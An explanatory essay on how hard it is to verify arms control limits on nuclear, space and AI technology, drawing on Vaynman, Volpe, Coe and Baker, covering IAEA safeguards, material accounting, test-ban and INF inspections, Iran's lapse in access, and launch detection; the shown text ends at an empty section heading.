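# How nuclear, space and AI technology spread, and what can be verified about each

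## What does it take to check another state's promise about a technology?

In arms control, states agree to limit weapons they could otherwise build, hold or use. Such an agreement is worth little to a government that cannot tell whether the other side is keeping it, so much of the bargaining is about verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is complying. How hard verification is depends a good deal on the technology, and nuclear weapons, spacecraft and artificial intelligence (AI) pose very different monitoring problems.

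A nuclear bomb needs fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), which states make in specialised plants. A satellite needs a launch, which is hot, bright and hard to hide. A finished AI model is a computer file that anyone who obtains it can copy and send over the internet. But building an advanced model takes thousands of scarce chips and the electricity to run them. AI therefore also has a physical bottleneck, meaning a scarce material, machine or facility without which nobody can build the capability. This bottleneck constrains a developer building a model much more than it constrains someone who obtains the finished file.

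### How developers make and run an AI model

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers. To train a language model, the developer feeds in text, has the model predict the next word or word fragment (a "token"), measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, and the developer adjusts the weights based on how well it does. Anyone with the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model to produce outputs, which is called inference. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download.

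Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight per token, so training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 475 years, while ten thousand such chips would need about seventeen days. At two bytes each, the trained weights take up 200 gigabytes and fit on a pocket drive. A foreign government might be able to detect the ten thousand chips, but it would have little hope of detecting the drive.

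### Spread and verifiability

How fast a technology spreads is a separate question from whether states can verify limits on it. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first developers to other states, firms and people, depends on cost, skill and access, while verification depends on evidence of whether states are keeping to the limits. *Dual Use Deception*, by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023), describes cases that show the difference. Combat aircraft had been in service around the world for decades when European and North American states capped their numbers in the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, with inspections to check the caps. The 1978–79 talks on anti-satellite weapons involved only the United States and the Soviet Union, yet the two governments could not work out how to verify a ban.

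The spread of a technology affects how hard it is to check promises about it. Each new holder is another party to watch. Falling costs help a technology spread between countries and also lead to more uses within each one, which makes inspection more dangerous for the host, as discussed below. But rapid spread does not prove that promises about a technology can't be checked. The two issues are especially easy to confuse with AI, where a promise not to copy a file differs from a promise not to train a model above a certain size, and checking each would require different evidence.

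### From a promise to a finding

Verification takes several steps and can fail at any of them. The parties first have to define the prohibited act. The act has to have a signature, which is a trace that can be measured from outside, such as heat, radiation, seismic waves or power use. Somebody then has to collect evidence of that trace and judge whether it amounts to a violation, early enough for the other side to respond.

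The naval treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 are among the simplest historical cases of checking such a promise. They limited the size, total tonnage and gun calibre of large warships, so a breach could be measured. Heavy armour and large guns distinguished warships from merchant ships, and shipyards built warships largely in the open. The treaties provided for no inspectors, and the evidence came from spies and newspapers. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reports that espionage could not catch small excesses of tonnage, but that these mattered little and the British Admiralty expected to notice a large one. A capital ship also took years to complete, which gave other states time to detect a breach.

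The same governments discussed limits on air forces but reached no agreement. British officials complained of "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation". A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, so other states would struggle to tell what it was for and would have little warning if it switched. Allied inspectors in Germany had faced the same problem after the First World War. They were told to separate general-purpose machinery from machinery meant for war material, such as lathes for gun barrels, but many of some 7,000 factories could make both civilian and military goods. The firm Rhein-Metall produced artillery under cover of railway work, according to a history that Vaynman and Volpe cite in their appendix.

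Negotiators have most control over how a treaty defines the banned activity, and that definition can determine how much access inspectors need. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning freely available fissile material into weapons. Production takes place slowly in a few large plants. Weaponisation is quick and small in scale, could happen at any of many military bases, and resembles ordinary explosives testing. Both bans aim to prevent the same weapon, but inspectors would need far more access to enforce the one on weaponisation.

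States have two main sets of tools for collecting evidence. National technical means are a state's own monitoring instruments, such as satellites and seismic sensors, which it uses without entering the other state's territory. In on-site inspections, foreign or international inspectors visit a facility with the host's consent. Coe and Vaynman draw the line slightly differently, based on whether the watched state has to help. Their category of unilateral monitoring also includes spies and intercepted messages, while cooperative monitoring includes permitted overflights and voluntary reports as well as inspections.

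### Why states refuse inspectors

Two rivals in an arms race would both save money by agreeing to stop, but such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman think this is because inspectors see more than compliance. The access that reveals a hidden weapon may also reveal a weak air defence, an empty depot or a dictator's daily route. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating, but they think this cannot be the whole answer, because a state that wants to prove its good faith can let inspectors in.

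They put this into a formal model. State B may try to arm in secret while state A watches. In each period B can pay a cost k for an attempt, which succeeds with probability λ. If B makes an attempt, A receives a warning with probability τ. In an agreement without inspections, B can be trusted to comply when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the total value that the two sides save by keeping the agreement rather than letting it collapse, and it is the most that A can offer B as a reward for good behaviour. G is what B would gain from having the new weapon, compared with its position after being caught and punished. δ, which is below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the reward that B should expect to lose by cheating, either because the weapon appears and everyone sees it or because A detects a failed attempt. The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost. Solving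 for τ gives a minimum quality of monitoring, which rises when B can arm faster or when the weapon would shift the balance of power further.

If state A's own intelligence falls short of the minimum monitoring it needs to check state B's compliance, B can make up the difference by admitting inspectors. But their reports also improve A's prospects in a war or an arms race, and beyond some level of openness A would do better to break the agreement and use what it has learned. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum level of monitoring the transparency requirement and the maximum the security requirement. An agreement with inspections is possible if the minimum is below the maximum. Otherwise, no level of access would be acceptable to both states, however much they would save.

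One surprising result is that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a viable agreement would always exist, however tempting the weapon, and monitoring would never need to be perfect. This is because under perfect monitoring, cheating would lead to the same arming and the same response as having no agreement, so neither side would risk anything by trying one. On this account, the obstacle to arms control is that inspections can also expose other secrets near what is being inspected.

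Iraq in the 1990s is their starkest example. The office responsible for concealing Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide serious weapons work. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to these places, and senior American officials took this as proof of hidden weapons. The formal model leaves out this kind of mistake, because it allows A to miss a violation but never to see one that is not there.

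Fear of embarrassment, like fear of espionage, can lead a state to oppose inspection. Britain opposed inspection of land and air forces between the world wars partly because its stocks had run so low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop believing in Britain's promise of protection if it saw how little Britain had. Better procedures can sometimes ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators dropped their demand for access anywhere at any time and devised a sensor for a single missile plant. It could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

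Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three settings (Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War) make up about 40 per cent of world military spending over two centuries, which shows that the trade-off matters. The figure is weaker evidence of how often the trade-off was the deciding obstacle elsewhere, because they chose the settings for variety rather than by sampling.

### Distinguishability and integration

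Vaynman and Volpe point out that nearly all technology is dual use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications, so the label alone can't explain why the trade-off is more severe for some technologies than others. They instead use two properties that vary between technologies.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military or prohibited uses from civilian or permitted ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes:

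- **Physical properties.** A warship differs from a freighter in size, shape and material, while some agents with both medical and military uses are microscopic.
- **Development pathway.** If the civilian and military versions need the same equipment and the same manufacturing steps, a state can go a long way towards a weapon while claiming peaceful aims.
- **Doctrine and deployment.** Armed forces may station or operate a technology in ways that civilians do not, as when they put missiles in buried silos.
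- **Speed of conversion.** The longer it takes to turn a civilian asset into a military one, the longer outsiders have to notice.

When distinguishability is low, a state has a detection problem, meaning it struggles to get enough information to notice a violation. It then needs better intelligence or more intrusive inspection.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Its two attributes are pervasiveness, which is the range and variety of uses, and marginal cost, which is what each further unit costs to develop and deploy. A low marginal cost encourages people to find new uses. Vaynman and Volpe also consider whether a technology began as a commercial product and whether advances in it spill over into other products. High integration creates a disclosure problem, the risk that monitoring reveals secrets unrelated to compliance.

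Vaynman and Volpe give the example of an agreement to limit armed drones. Inspectors in a civilian drone factory might learn the weak points of military drones outside the agreement, or how many drones the country could build in wartime and which buildings to bomb to prevent it. They might also learn the design of a valuable commercial power system. At an airbase, they would see whatever else was parked there. A nuclear plant is separate from most other military activity, so inspecting it reveals less. Vaynman and Volpe grade a technology's military and civilian integration separately because the two can differ. Armies use artillery everywhere, for example, but civilians use it for little beyond avalanche control. They also assume that governments protect their forces first and their industries next.

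Two properties, each high or low, give four combinations. The table shows what Vaynman and Volpe expect of each combination and how they graded the historical record against that expectation.

| Technology | Name of the zone | Expected result | Episodes | Support, as graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable, niche | Permissive zone | Best prospects, with many ways to verify | 2 | 2 strong |
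| Indistinguishable, niche | Detection constraint | Modest prospects: intrusive inspection of a narrow set of activities | 6 | 4 strong, 2 neutral |
| Distinguishable, ubiquitous | Disclosure constraint | Modest prospects: states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspectors | 16 | 13 strong, 3 neutral |
| Indistinguishable, ubiquitous | Dead zone | Worst prospects: states reject most options | 5 | 4 strong, 1 moderate |

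Verification fails in the "dead zone" because easing either the detection problem or the disclosure problem worsens the other. A government that cannot tell a weapon from a civilian product must inspect more closely, but a host that uses the technology throughout its army and economy cannot safely allow close inspection. Cyber weapons are in this zone, as drones have been since 2006. Nuclear technology falls under the detection constraint, and warships fall under the disclosure constraint.

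### What the 29 episodes can prove

The data set covers 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as platforms for weapons. Five of them (biological agents, drones, firearms, rockets and space systems) changed enough over time to count as two episodes each, for a total of 29 episodes. For each episode, Vaynman and Volpe wrote a case study, rated each attribute "high" or "low", and examined what states had negotiated and why talks failed. They included every technology that met their criteria, and checked the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010 to make sure they had not missed any that states had limited.

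The record of 23 strong results, one moderate, five neutral and none against deserves some discounting. Vaynman and Volpe graded the cases under their own codebook, which requires weighing attributes against one another but sets no weights, so a technology with mixed attributes could be graded either way. More than half the episodes fall in a single zone, and several of its rows rest on the same handful of treaties. The predictions for the middle zones also fit a wide range of outcomes. Both the nuclear inspection regime and the failure to agree on rockets before 1970 count as strong support for the detection constraint. Motor vehicles count as strong support for the dead zone, but perhaps nobody wanted to limit them. *Dual Use Deception* lists no agreement on them and no consideration of one, whereas it does list consideration of agreements on cyber weapons, drones and satellites.

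Causes are even harder to establish than grades. The superpowers failed to freeze their missile forces in 1964 but succeeded in limiting them in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to a change in the rockets, whose military and civilian versions had come to look different. Both explanations fit the outcome, and Jane Vaynman co-wrote both papers.

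The cases do support a mechanism. In several of them, officials at the time gave detection or disclosure as their reason for rejecting a proposal, which is better evidence than a matching pair of grades. Vaynman and Volpe also deliberately hold other factors equal, including the balance of power, domestic politics and the quality of monitoring tools. A better sensor could make an agreement possible even where their grades would rule it out. Politics can matter as much as monitoring tools. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can itself make arms control possible.

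Vaynman and Volpe's rules also exclude components, technologies that merely enable or improve weapons, support functions such as communications, and means of production. In a quick grading of examples, they class semiconductors and high-performance computers as indistinguishable and highly integrated. They leave both out of the data because states have had little reason to restrain them, so counting the lack of treaties as evidence would bias the results in the theory's favor. AI is not among the 24 technologies either, so they base their pessimism about controlling it on the theory rather than on any AI case in their data.

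## Why can nuclear programmes be checked, and where does checking fail?

Nuclear technology has more than fifty years of inspection history, while AI has almost none. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts over a dozen international agreements with verification requirements. Some commit states without nuclear weapons never to acquire them, some limited the American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and others ban test explosions. Inspectors have done well at the sites they knew about, and the serious failures came at undeclared sites or after a government shut inspectors out.

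### What a nuclear programme leaves to observe

Fissile material is the hardest part of a bomb to acquire, while Baker describes design and assembly as relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare and give off radiation, so they are easier to track than most industrial goods. States obtain weapon-usable material by enrichment, which raises the share of one isotope in uranium, or by reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Allison and Herzog (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that both activities either produce detectable emissions or need plants large enough to see. Thermal infrared satellites can also detect heat from reactors and enrichment facilities. Weaponisation leaves much less to see, so monitoring has concentrated on the production of fissile material.

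A nuclear test explosion is hard to hide. It sends seismic waves through the ground and sound waves through air or water, and it can release radioactive particles that drift with the wind. The International Monitoring System, a network of about 300 sensor stations, records all of these. Analysts locate the source from the waves, as seismologists locate an earthquake, or use a model of the world's winds to trace the particles back to where they came from. The system detected all six of North Korea's known tests. States set it up for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so.

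Deployed nuclear weapons are monitored mainly by watching the missiles, submarines and aircraft that carry them. Satellites can count missile silos and bombers, and radar can follow test flights. Some US–Soviet treaties made this easier by banning nets over mobile missiles and the jamming of satellites, or by requiring the owner to open a roof so that satellites could photograph what was inside. The treaties limited deployed weapons but not stored warheads, which are hard to spot by satellite because they are small and do not need to move.

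### What inspectors do at a declared plant

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency calls its checks safeguards. At known plants, they are meant to discover whether anyone has diverted material from civilian use, and to do so before a state could finish a weapon.

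The process starts with the state declaring every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from mines, mills and some waste sites, and submitting the design of each. Inspectors compare the plans with the building during and after construction. Operators keep accounts of how much material each area holds and what moves in and out. Even a false declaration can help inspectors, because the details it contains give them more to check. Syria, for example, told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but according to the shipping papers the barite was for acid filtration. The IAEA listed the discrepancy in a report concluding that Syria had very probably tried to build a secret reactor.

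Inspectors usually visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, and add some random visits at short notice. Much of their work is simply counting containers, weighing them and measuring their radiation. Quick, rough measurements of many containers would reveal if a state had emptied a few of them, but detecting a small amount taken from each of many containers requires more precise tests, which inspectors run on a random sample. The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection for the most sensitive material.

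Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. If a tamper-indicating seal is intact and the footage shows nobody entering the store, inspectors can rely on the previous measurement instead of repeating it. The agency must also protect its own equipment, so it seals the cameras, authenticates their data and tests its instruments against reference materials.

When the figures do not match, the agency asks the state to explain, measures again, or requests a special inspection with wider access. If it still cannot verify compliance, it can report the state to the UN Security Council without proving that material went into a weapons programme. But according to Baker, it seems to do so only when there is fairly clear evidence of a serious violation. The NPT sets no penalty, so other governments decide how to respond.

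### Why the books never balance exactly

Material accounting compares what a plant should contain with what operators and inspectors find there. Over any period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 7,000 kg, ships 6,900 kg and finds 590 kg at the end. It should have 600 kg, so 10 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have taken it, but some plutonium also sticks in pipes or leaves with the waste, and every measurement has an error, so even an honest operator will almost never report a difference of exactly zero.

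At a plant that handles 7,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent amounts to 70 kg. The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, its estimate of how much a state needs for one weapon, is 8 kg, and some critics think that is too high. An apparent shortfall of 10 kg could therefore be more than one weapon's worth of stolen plutonium, or it could be measurement error.

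The ratio of 70 to 8 understates the problem. If the 70 kg is the standard deviation of the annual balance and errors are normally distributed, inspectors who tolerate one false alarm in twenty years would have to ignore any shortfall below 1.645 × 70, or about 115 kg. They would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft only if it were at least about 230 kg, or nearly 29 significant quantities. To detect a loss of 8 kg with the same confidence, they would need a standard deviation of about 2.4 kg, or 0.035 per cent of the year's throughput.

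Closing the accounts every month helps detect a sudden theft, because 1 per cent of a month's throughput is only about 6 kg. It helps much less in detecting someone who takes a little each month. Random errors partly cancel over a year, but a scale that reads high in January will probably still read high in December, so its errors accumulate.

Seals, cameras and other monitoring make up for the limits of measurement. They show whether anyone has opened a container or moved material by an unapproved route, which doesn't require weighing plutonium to a fraction of a per cent. In areas that are unsafe for people, the agency installs radiation detectors and automatic item counters. It also requires operators to declare certain deliveries on arrival and hold them for a set time, during which inspectors may visit at short notice. Anyone diverting material would have to defeat several of these measures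 at once while keeping the accounts plausible.

Baker finds no case in about fifty years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a plant under these safeguards. This is encouraging, but it does not prove that inspectors would have caught every attempt. States that wanted a weapon could instead build an undeclared plant.

### Iraq and the undeclared plants

IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites while a secret weapons programme operated in adjacent buildings. The agency learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after the Gulf War of 1991. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities that the standard safeguards did not detect.

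The negotiators of the original safeguards agreements did not design them to find secret plants. Experts whom Baker cites say the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to discover and report such plants, thought few states could build a complete fuel cycle alone, and believed no government would accept inspectors with wider powers. Baker notes that these experts offer little evidence for their account. If they are right, the gap came from political and technical assumptions that had become outdated, not from the measuring instruments.

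After Iraq, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, which a state can accept on top of its basic safeguards agreement. It requires the state to report more of its nuclear activities, including some research and equipment manufacture that involves no nuclear material, and it lets inspectors visit the sites of those activities at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can also ask to take environmental samples at almost any other location, by wiping surfaces with a cloth that laboratories then search for particles of nuclear material. A state that cannot grant access must try to satisfy the agency in another way, such as by allowing a visit to an adjacent site.

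Environmental sampling avoids the weakness of material accounting because inspectors do not need to know how many kilograms are missing. A few unexplained particles can show that someone handled nuclear material where the state had reported none. Samples from three suspect sites in Iran contained processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain.

But inspectors first need to know where to take swipe samples. Baker concludes that the IAEA has no comprehensive method of its own for finding secret plants and that tips from national intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable. The agencies also benefit from the inspectors' findings, because other governments may distrust a claim from one country's spies, especially if they will not say how they know.

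No state is known to have built a secret plant for producing fissile material while the Additional Protocol was in force on its territory. But the Protocol has a shorter record than the original safeguards, and acceptance is voluntary. A government planning a secret plant has good reason to decline. Evaluation is also slow in states that do accept. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states that had both the Protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, and could not yet conclude that those 60 had no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

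### Why states accepted inspection

The NPT allowed its members without nuclear weapons to keep civilian nuclear industries, including plants that could produce fissile material, as long as they renounced the bomb and accepted inspection. In return, the five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers promised to share peaceful technology and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

Inspection was essential to this bargain because the same plant can serve a power station or a weapons programme. A senior American official said in 1967 that governments could often locate nuclear plants on their own, but "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection".

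Vaynman and Volpe argue that states are willing to admit inspectors because nuclear technology has low integration, which limits what else inspectors can learn. Private talks between West Germany and the United States in 1967 support this explanation. West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets from the civilian nuclear industry, but they raised no security concern beyond that industry. They also thought the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if inspections confirmed that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

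Negotiators dealt with some of the commercial fears. The nuclear powers volunteered their commercial plants for safeguards so that their competitors would not be at a disadvantage, and Japan pressed for strict rules on what inspectors could disclose. An IAEA report that Baker quotes found no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970, although the agency was assessing its own conduct.

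The bargain has other explanations. Both superpowers wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and could put pressure on smaller states, some of which won concessions for joining. The West German talks are good evidence of what one government feared, but they do not show how much low integration mattered compared with superpower pressure.

### The 1963 dispute over inspections

The Soviet Union was much less willing to let foreigners visit the sites of suspected underground tests. It had been negotiating with the United States and Britain since 1958 over a ban on all nuclear tests. Each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere with its own instruments, but seismologists at the time could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States therefore proposed a yearly quota of visits to the sites of unexplained tremors.

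Washington first asked for about twenty visits a year and had come down to seven by early 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. He believed an American negotiator had indicated that this would be enough, but the Americans denied it.

Neither number came from a calculation of what verification required. If monitors recorded 100 ambiguous tremors in a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose which to visit at random, three visits would give a 3 per cent chance of reaching the site of the test and seven visits a 7 per cent chance. If ten of the tremors were secret tests, the chance of reaching at least one would be 27 per cent with three visits and 53 per cent with seven. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. The difference between the two offers therefore mattered much more against a series of tests than against a single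 one.

Politics made the gap hard to close. President Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, where many members thought even seven visits were too few. Khrushchev regarded inspection as a cover for spying and said he had struggled to persuade his colleagues to accept three. Inspectors checking a declared reactor visit a known site, but inspectors following up a tremor might need to go anywhere in the country. In August 1963 the three governments settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and underground testing continued for decades.

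### Telling one missile from another

The Soviet government also rejected inspections in the arms talks of the early 1970s, again citing espionage, and the resulting limits relied on satellites for verification. By 1987 it was willing to accept inspections. In that year's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the two superpowers agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km.

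The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25. Both travelled on trucks and, according to The Moscow Times (2012), had been made at the same plant in Votkinsk. American officials feared that the Soviet Union might hide an SS-20 inside the slightly larger SS-25. Monitors with a sensor could check missiles leaving the plant, but the Soviet Union was also converting some SS-20 bases to hold SS-25s. Inspectors needed a way to tell what was in the sealed canisters at those bases.

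The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so the two sides agreed that inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the fast neutrons coming through the canister wall. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured both types of missile at two Soviet bases, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmarks. On later visits, inspectors took readings from outside the canister while their hosts watched and recorded the same data. If a reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark, the missile passed. Otherwise the hosts had to open the canister. Inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened regardless of the readings.

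A margin of 50 per cent was tight enough here because the violation was large compared with the error. Inspectors only had to tell one warhead from three, whereas an error of 1 per cent is enough to defeat plutonium accounting. They could use a fairly crude instrument and didn't need to see how a warhead was built, which also kept the disclosure problem small.

This was the INF Treaty's only verification measure dealing with the weapons' nuclear components, according to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, the American weapons laboratory that designed the detectors. Under later treaties, inspectors could instead use the same equipment to check that an object the host had declared non-nuclear emitted no telltale neutrons, according to Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*.

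### When a government shuts inspectors out

North Korea shows how little detection can achieve by itself. Soon after it accepted safeguards in the early 1990s, inspectors found that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. This finding, together with tips from other states, suggested that it was hiding facilities. North Korea refused the access that could have settled the matter, and years of diplomacy failed to stop the programme. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

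In Iran, inspectors lost access during a war. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. The Iranian news site Tabnak has published what it presents as the agency's report of 13 November 2026, *Text of Rafael Grossi's Report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026). According to this document, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation in July 2025, agreed to new inspection procedures in September and declared that agreement void in November. In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without information and access it could not conclude that all declared material remained in peaceful use.

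Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites by 19 November 2026, when the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's nuclear facilities had also been attacked in a second war, which began in February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026) reports that the agency was asking for "incremental steps" to restore access. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in September.

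The IAEA last estimated Iran's most highly enriched stock at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, as of 13 June 2025, according to Libnanews (2026), in *Iran: IAEA calls for return of inspections*. At that level of enrichment, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing started. Inspectors were due there the next day but have never seen it. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes its growing concern.

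After seventeen months without access, the accounting equation is of little use, because the agency cannot measure the closing stock. None of this proves that Iran has diverted anything. The strikes may also have made access harder to restore. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that a government expecting another attack would worry about inspectors recording where its remaining uranium is, because an enemy could use that information to choose targets.

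The United States and Russia no longer inspect each other's nuclear forces either. New START, their last arms control treaty, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let inspectors count the warheads on individual missiles. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Neither country now has a treaty right to inspect the other's nuclear bases. Both can still count silos, submarines and bombers by national technical means, but these cannot reliably show how many warheads a missile carries.

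### How fast the bomb spread

Helped by spies, the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. The essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that the spies made up less than 0.1 per cent of employees on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, but passed on about 10,000 pages of its technical material.

Historians disagree about how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union. David Holloway cites estimates that it could have built a bomb without espionage by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did. Michael Gordin is less sure that espionage saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked and adapted what they received, though he accepts that it greatly reduced their uncertainty. The essay favours Holloway's view, because checking data is usually easier than producing it, but treats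 his figure as a subjective guess. Even a small gain may have mattered. Stalin supported North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the United States from intervening.

Stolen documents reduced the research the Soviet Union had to do, but it still had to find uranium and build an industry to process it. It could do this quickly because it already had strong physicists, chemists and engineers. Most countries had less to build on. More than eighty years after the first test, only nine states have nuclear weapons. South Africa also built some but later gave them up. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued the bomb as non-nuclear-weapon members of the NPT, none of which acquired it while still a member. The scarcity of fissile material, the risk of discovery, alliances and diplomatic pressure probably all contributed to this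 record, but the history does not show clearly how much each one mattered.

Allison and Herzog worry that secret programmes may become easier to hide. They define a Relative Advantage Index, RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t), where P is the ability of states seeking a bomb to avoid detection and D is the ability of others to detect them. They set P at 20 and D at 50 today, so the index starts at −30, which favours the detectors. They assume that commercial technologies such as AI will raise P along an S-shaped curve, while D will improve in occasional jumps, often after a crisis like the discovery of Iraq's programme.

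These starting values are assumptions, and the model is meant as an aid to thinking, not a forecast. Its pessimistic scenarios also depend on more than easier access to expertise. A state with better design advice would still need fissile material, so detectors would be most likely to lose their advantage if new technology also made the plants that produce it smaller or harder to recognise.

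## What does a space launch reveal, and what does it leave hidden?

A satellite 500 km above the Earth must move at about 7.6 km per second to stay in orbit, and so far only large rockets can get one up to that speed. The speed a rocket gains depends on how much of its mass it burns:

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here vₑ is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass at lift-off and m₁ is its mass when the fuel runs out. Reaching low orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 km per second, which includes the speed lost to gravity and air resistance on the way up. If the exhaust leaves at 3.3 km per second, a single-stage rocket must weigh about 17 times as much at lift-off as at burnout, so 94 per cent of it is propellant. Real rockets lower this requirement by dropping empty stages. Burning that much propellant within minutes produces heat and sound that instruments can detect from thousands of kilometres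 away.

The rocket and its launch site are the main physical obstacle for a space programme, and few states have overcome it. The Soviet Union reached orbit on 4 October 1957 and the United States about four months later, according to New Space Economy's *Timeline of First Orbital Launches by Country*. France followed in 1965, and Japan and China in 1970. These first five countries took less than thirteen years, but the next eight took more than fifty, bringing New Space Economy's total to thirteen in early 2026. One of the eight was South Korea, which reached orbit in June 2022 with its Nuri rocket.

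The total depends on the counting rules. Statista also counted thirteen in 2022, plus the European Space Agency, but only eleven of those programmes were still active. It treated Russia and Ukraine as separate successors to the Soviet programme, and included British and French national programmes that had ended.

Owning a satellite is much easier than launching one. By 2025, 109 countries had put at least one in orbit, many by buying room on someone else's rocket, according to OECD's *The Space Economy at a Glance 2026* (2026). The OECD report counts 181 American launch attempts that year, 92 Chinese and 8 European. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* lists 193 for the United States, 93 for China and 17 for Russia. Some of the difference in the American totals may be because BryceTech counts Rocket Lab, which has a New Zealand subsidiary, as American. On either count, satellites from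 many countries pass through a small number of launch sites.

### What sensors pick up

The United States has infrared satellites that continuously scan the whole Earth for the heat of rocket engines. *Verifying Compliance* (Silverstein, 2023) reports that no other country has global coverage. Russia has more than a dozen fixed radars that can detect launches about 6,000 km away, and warning satellites whose orbits favour the far north. China relies on large ground radars and appears to have a first set of warning satellites, while Japan and South Korea mainly watch North Korea. The international sensor network that monitors for nuclear tests can also detect launches by picking up sound waves too low for people to hear, and independent analysts have already used its data to do this.

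Infrared sensors can show where a rocket took off and which way it went. Radars and telescopes then track it. If its speed at burnout is too low for orbit, the payload will fall back to Earth, as a missile's warhead does. If the payload reaches orbit, a few measurements are enough to calculate its path, because gravity determines nearly all of it. At 500 km, an orbit takes about 94 minutes while the Earth turns underneath, so a satellite in a near-polar orbit comes within view of almost any tracking station several times a day. A government can't hide a satellite the way it can hide an enrichment plant by building it underground.

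Tracking still has gaps. Most sensors are in the northern hemisphere, and Silverstein found no organisation that covers every orbit. Companies have begun to fill some of these gaps. ExoAnalytic Solutions uses more than 250 telescopes to watch the high orbits where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation, LeoLabs tracks thousands of objects in low orbit with seven radars, and HEO Robotics uses satellites to photograph other spacecraft.

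### What the register leaves out

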